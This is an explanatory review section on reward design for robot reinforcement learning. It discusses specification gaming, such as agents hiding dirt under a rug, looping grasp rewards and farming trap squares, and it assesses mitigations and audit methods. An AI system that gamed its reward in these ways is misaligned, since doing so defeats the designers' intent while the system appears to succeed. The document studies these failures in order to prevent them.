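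However, mistakes are harder to trace in learned rewards than in hand-written ones. Anyone who reads the brick-stacking reward can connect the flipped brick to the measurement at its bottom face. If a progress model accepts an empty drawer, there is no line of code to trace the error to, and testing the model on successful demonstrations may not reveal the problem. FLORA's programs are easier to inspect because a designer can read the conditions for each stage, but they depend on a vision system that can't be inspected this way. The practical test for a network is to show it attempts that look finished but are not, which requires the designer to anticipate failures such as the empty drawer.

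## Methods for keeping behaviour close to the intended task

Designers can make bad outcomes less likely even when they can't foresee every failure. They can change the reward as training goes on, limit what the robot may do, or reduce the influence of a reward that may be wrong.

### Teaching the task before the manner

Designers often add penalties for jerky or wasteful movement, but these can keep an untrained robot arm from moving enough to discover how to do the task. One remedy is to add the penalties only after the arm has learned the task.

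Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, split the reward into a base reward for the task and further terms for how the robot should behave. Training began with the base reward and later switched to the full reward in one step. Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, made the switch gradual. Their reward for each step is

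(1 − w) × base reward + w × behaviour reward

The weight w starts at zero. Once the average base reward levels off at more than 1.5 times what a random policy earned, the program raises w steadily to its target over 200,000 steps. It stores the two parts of each reward separately, so it can recalculate the rewards for old experience whenever w changes.

They tested the curriculum on four simulated manipulation tasks, such as picking up a cube or pulling one closer with a tool, using two learning algorithms and three runs each. The behaviour terms penalised effort, jerk and abrupt changes of command. With a target weight of 0.25, average success was 97.6% with the curriculum, compared with 62.1% for arms that had the full reward from the start. For a simulated wheeled robot that had to drive around obstacles, success rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. With a target weight of 0.75, success on the manipulation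 tasks was near zero with or without the curriculum.

The average total reward rose from about zero to 0.26 on the tool task, but fell slightly on picking up a cube and on pulling one without a tool. The method therefore seems to help most where the penalties had prevented the arm from finding the task at all. The timing of the switch mattered little, provided the first stage was long enough.

It is less clear why the method works. In the 2024 experiments, the benefit seemed to come from the networks trained in the first stage, and discarding the old experience made little difference. In a 2026 comparison with only two runs per condition, restarting the networks at the switch disrupted training for a while, but performance ended up about the same.

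Training still ends on the full reward, so a curriculum can't fix a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The wheeled robot earned 10 once for reaching its goal, while the terms for speed, smoothness and path could together earn it up to 1.5 per step. At w = 0.5 that is 0.75 per step, so 14 steps at the maximum would outweigh the goal reward. When the researchers let w shrink the goal reward as well, one of the two algorithms had trouble learning the task. They concluded that ignoring the goal had become the better policy, so they kept the goal reward at full weight. A curriculum also doesn't correct a mistake in the base reward. If flipping a brick earns the base reward, the arm learns to flip it in the first stage and to flip it smoothly in the second.

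### Starting sparse and adding guidance later

In *From Sparse to Dense*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) delay guidance rather than penalties. Their agents first earn reward only for reaching the goal, much as toddlers explore before they pursue particular aims. Later, the agents also receive a potential-based reward for getting closer to the goal. In principle, adding this kind of reward leaves the best policies unchanged, so the switch shouldn't change the task the robot is meant to learn.

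In one experiment, a simulated UR5 industrial arm had to reach randomly placed targets. The researchers ran at least six trials per condition.

| Reward during training | Final score |
|---|---|
| Sparse throughout | 0 |
| Dense throughout | 64.2 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 1/12 of training | 65.5 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 1/6 | 65.7 |
| Sparse, then dense after about 1/4 | 94.2 |
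| Dense, then sparse, at any of these times | 0 |

Only the latest switch clearly beat the dense reward. The best switch time varied between tasks: the middle one was best for a simulated cart with a pole, but worst of all the conditions in a lunar landing task. Picking the best of three switch times after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is, because the dense reward had only one setting.

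The arm scored zero with the sparse reward alone, so the early stage probably helped by providing varied experience, not early successes. Park and colleagues propose that the switch leads training to flatter minima, meaning policies whose quality changes little when the network's weights change slightly. Their figures for the arm don't fit this well, because the best policies had sharper minima than those in all the conditions that scored zero. Measured sharpness was 0.61 for the best policies, compared with 0.09 with sparse rewards throughout and 0.47 to 0.56 with the switch from dense to sparse.

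The arm only had to reach a point, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method helps with grasping or stacking. The method also can't correct a flawed success test. For example, an arm that arrives too fast to pick anything up would still pass a test based on distance alone.

### Fading the shaping out

Designers can also reduce guidance during training until only the task reward remains. In Behboudian and colleagues' method, the coefficient on the shaping reward, c, falls evenly from 1 to 0.

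Suppose a robot arm gets a reward of 0.25c for every step it holds a brick, with no limit on the number of steps, and c falls linearly from 1 to 0 over training. Stacking the brick takes 15 unrewarded steps, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, holding is worth 25c and stacking 8.6, so holding is better until c drops below 0.34. The reward therefore favours holding for the first two thirds of training, which leaves only the last third to unlearn it, and by then the arm may seldom try anything else.

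A faster schedule would shorten that period, but it may be safer to start fading only once the arm succeeds regularly, much as Freitag and colleagues wait for the base reward to level off. The program also has to recalculate the rewards for stored experience, or the arm will keep learning from the old ones. Even with a well-timed schedule, the arm ends up training on the task reward, including any faults in it.

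### A limit in place of a penalty

With a penalty, every bit of cost the robot avoids raises its return. A constraint only requires the robot to keep the total cost under a limit while maximising its return, so it gains nothing by reducing the cost further.

For an arm that needed 150 steps to build a stack, a penalty of 0.003 per moving step made standing still the best policy. If the designer replaces the penalty with a constraint of at most 200 moving steps per episode, the arm can build the stack without penalty, and standing still earns no reward. Learning algorithms often approximate a constraint with a penalty whose weight rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below. The designer still has to choose the limit, and Freitag and colleagues point out that energy use and smoothness have no natural limit.

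In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) tests a cleaning agent on a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. The agent can carry one piece at a time to the bin or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the squares that don't look dirty, so covering a piece improves the reading as much as picking it up.

An agent trained on the sensor's count covered two pieces of dirt and delivered none. Osei then subtracted 2 from the reward each time the agent covered a piece, and another 2 if it was still carrying one when the episode ended. An agent trained with these penalties covered none and delivered two. Both agents finished with the same sensor reading, 23 out of a possible 24.

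This is a fixed penalty, although Osei presents it as a form of constrained learning. A true constraint appears only in a proof. Every piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has been delivered, covered or left in the agent's hands, so

gain in sensor reading = deliveries + penalised events

If the program allows at most K penalised events, the number of deliveries is at least the sensor gain minus K. Osei did not train an agent under such a cap.

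The same equation shows that the designer had to know which behaviour to penalise. Subtracting 1 per penalised event from the sensor gain leaves exactly the number of deliveries, so the penalty supplies the information that the sensor lacked. A robot that found another way to hide dirt, such as blocking the sensor, would avoid the penalty.

The equation also ignores discounting. At the discount factor of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that arrives 14 steps after a pickup is worth only 0.98, less than the 1 that the pickup earned. An agent can therefore gain by picking up dirt early and never delivering it, though delivering it would earn more. This may have affected the new agent, which had one penalised event and covered nothing. That implies it finished holding a piece, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandonment.

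The improvement can't be credited to the penalty alone. The new agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of genuine cleaning made up half of each training batch. Both agents were trained and scored on a single layout.

Sibling Rivalry, Trott and colleagues' method of comparing paired attempts, targets dead ends that the designer hasn't identified. It scores attempts only by where they end, so an arm that knocks over a glass on its way to the goal still counts as successful.

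### Trusting an uncertain reward less

Training can also give less weight to a reward when there are signs that it may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses two such signs. One is disagreement between five separately initialised estimates of an action's value, and the other is disagreement between annotators about its reward. With the settings in the experiments, the agent scores each action as

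average estimated value / (1 + spread of the estimates + spread of the annotators)

where each spread is a standard deviation. An action worth 10 with both spreads at 1 scores 3.3, so the agent prefers a certain 4.

Singha tested this on grids where the agent receives 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step, but also receives 4 every time it enters a trap square. On a 10-by-10 grid with three traps, a standard deep Q-network entered them 4,289.5 times on average over the last 100 training episodes. The new method reduced this to 274, a drop of 93.6%. An established constrained method did no better than the standard network, with 4,301 visits.

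An agent can avoid traps and still fail to reach the goal. In a 6-by-6 grid, the agent almost never entered the trap, but its true return was −4.0, the total for 40 steps without reaching the goal. Its return under the written reward was 9.1, roughly what a direct walk to the goal would earn, which is hard to reconcile with the true return. Singha reports a gap of 3.2 between the written and true returns, but the paper's definition and its own figures give 13.1.

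The annotators were simulated, and one of them gave much noisier ratings at the traps than elsewhere, so their disagreement effectively marked the squares to avoid. Trap visits still fell from 16.2 to 4 per episode when the agent used only the disagreement between its own estimates, and they fell to about zero when it used both kinds of disagreement.

Another problem with the formula is that uncertainty can raise a score when the value is negative. A certain loss of 4 scores −4, but the same loss with a total spread of 1 scores −2, so the agent prefers the uncertain loss. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers a score covers only positive values.

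Singha tested the method on two simulated walking robots, but not on robot arms or physical robots. Singha reports that the method kept one of the simulated robots at a return of about 110, while standard algorithms reached about 350. A reference policy with a penalty on joint acceleration had averaged 108. Singha takes the much higher returns as a sign that the robots were exploiting the simulator, but by that standard a method that simply learned less would also look safer.

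Checking for disagreement between evaluators does not catch a mistake they all make. The evaluators who thought a hand in front of an object was grasping it all had the same camera view, so additional evaluators would probably have made the same mistake.

### Preparing for the worst plausible reward

Liu and colleagues train the new policy against the worst true reward that has an assumed correlation of r with the written reward. This gives a lower bound on how much the new policy improves on the reference policy.

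After rescaling, both rewards average 0 under the reference policy and have a standard deviation of 1. Let x be the new policy's average written reward, and let D measure how much the situations it encounters differ from those of the reference policy. The improvement in true reward is then at least

r·x − √(1 − r²) · √(D − x²)

Training maximises this lower bound. Suppose a new policy has x = 1 and D = 5. With r = 0.9, the bound is 0.03, so the policy is guaranteed to be at least slightly better than the reference policy. With r = 0.4, the bound is −1.43, so keeping the reference policy, which scores 0, is safer.

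For a robot arm, the reference policy might come from imitating demonstrations. If that policy never turns a brick over, the divergence D becomes infinite for a policy that does, so training should avoid the flip. The same rule also discourages a better grip if no demonstrator used it.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control, a tomato-watering grid and a language model, but not on robots. The method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that penalises departures from the reference policy, and its true returns were competitive. The worst-case advantage is partly expected because the method trains for worst-case returns.

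The earlier method's policies sometimes entered situations that the reference policy never encountered. The researchers found that the network that estimates how far the two policies differ had received too little training. Training it more reduced the problem, which suggests that the accuracy of this estimate limits the protection.

The designer also has to choose r without knowing the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and chose ones between 0.3 and 0.9. If the real correlation is lower than the chosen value, the guarantee no longer holds. The method also does not improve on bad behaviour that the reference policy already shows and the written reward favours.

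### Checks that don't rely on the reward

None of these methods removes the need to test the trained robot. Bahrpeyma notes that in classical reward shaping, the original objective remains the standard for judging the result. The robot's successes should be counted separately, using a test that shares as little as possible with the reward. If both rely on the same faulty camera, both can record a success when the robot has failed.

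Designers can then watch the failed attempts with the highest returns. RoboLongR's correction step automates part of this by looking for failed attempts with high progress scores. Designers also need to occasionally inspect attempts that count as successes, since the success test may be wrong.

A fair test of a reward that changes during training compares it with the best fixed reward, with similar effort spent on tuning both. Otherwise the changing reward may look useful only because the fixed reward's weights were badly chosen.

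A more demanding check is to give the robot deliberately wrong guidance, such as a potential that rises towards the wrong tray. If the potential-based shaping is correct, the best policy stays the same, although the robot may take longer to learn it. Bahrpeyma notes that parts of modern training programs, including stored experience and reward normalisation, affect such guarantees, so it is worth testing the whole program and not just the formula.

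### Auditing a pick-and-place reward

Suppose an arm has to put a block in a tray. The designer has written three reward terms:

- 1 each time the fingers close on the block
- 0.1 for every step with the block more than 3 cm above the table
- 10 when the block comes within 5 cm of a point in the tray, which also ends the episode

The discount factor is 0.99. The arm first grasps the block when 130 steps remain, and a competent arm needs 30 more steps to reach the tray. The table gives the return from the first grasp onward, before and after two repairs.

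| Behaviour | Reward as written | Grasp reward limited to once | Lifting reward also made potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp and release every 4 steps, without lifting | 18.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lift the block and hold it until time runs out | 8.3 | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| Carry the block to the tray | 11.0 | 11.0 | 8.4 |

Looping gives the highest return under the original reward, a fault the designer can find by calculating the returns before training. During training, the designer would see the return rise towards 18.6 while the success rate stayed at zero. A demonstration of the task would score only 11.0, which suggests that the fault is in the reward rather than the learning algorithm.

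Limiting the grasp reward to once per episode makes carrying the block to the tray the best behaviour for a reliable arm. But if the arm drops the block in a failed attempt and receives no further reward, it must succeed in more than 63% of its attempts for carrying to yield a higher average return than holding. An arm that succeeds half the time would average 7.3 by trying to carry the block and get 8.3 by holding it. Watching the unsuccessful episodes with the highest returns would show the arm holding the block until time ran out. Comparing the trained arm's return with the demonstration's would suggest a training failure, which is an incomplete explanation.

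If the learning algorithm treats the time limit as an interruption, holding is worth 11.0, the same as carrying. Making the lifting reward potential-based removes the gain from holding in either case.

The table doesn't show the remaining fault. The episode ends when the block comes within 5 cm of the target point, before the arm has let go, so the arm never has to learn to release it. The return and the built-in success rate would both look excellent, but a separate test that requires the block to rest in the tray with the gripper well clear of it would give a success rate of zero.

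Deliberately adding wrong guidance can reveal a mistake in the new lifting term. Suppose the program fails to set the potential to zero when time runs out, and the designer adds a potential of 40 for holding the block over the wrong tray. The arm can earn 11.8 by waiting there until the end, but only 8.4 by going to the right tray. If the final potential is set to zero, waiting at the wrong tray earns only the 1.0 for the grasp.

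If the arm still goes to the wrong tray after a change to the reward, the designer should compare the returns from the two trays before changing it again. The right tray may already give the higher return, but strong guidance toward the wrong one can keep the arm from ever finding it.
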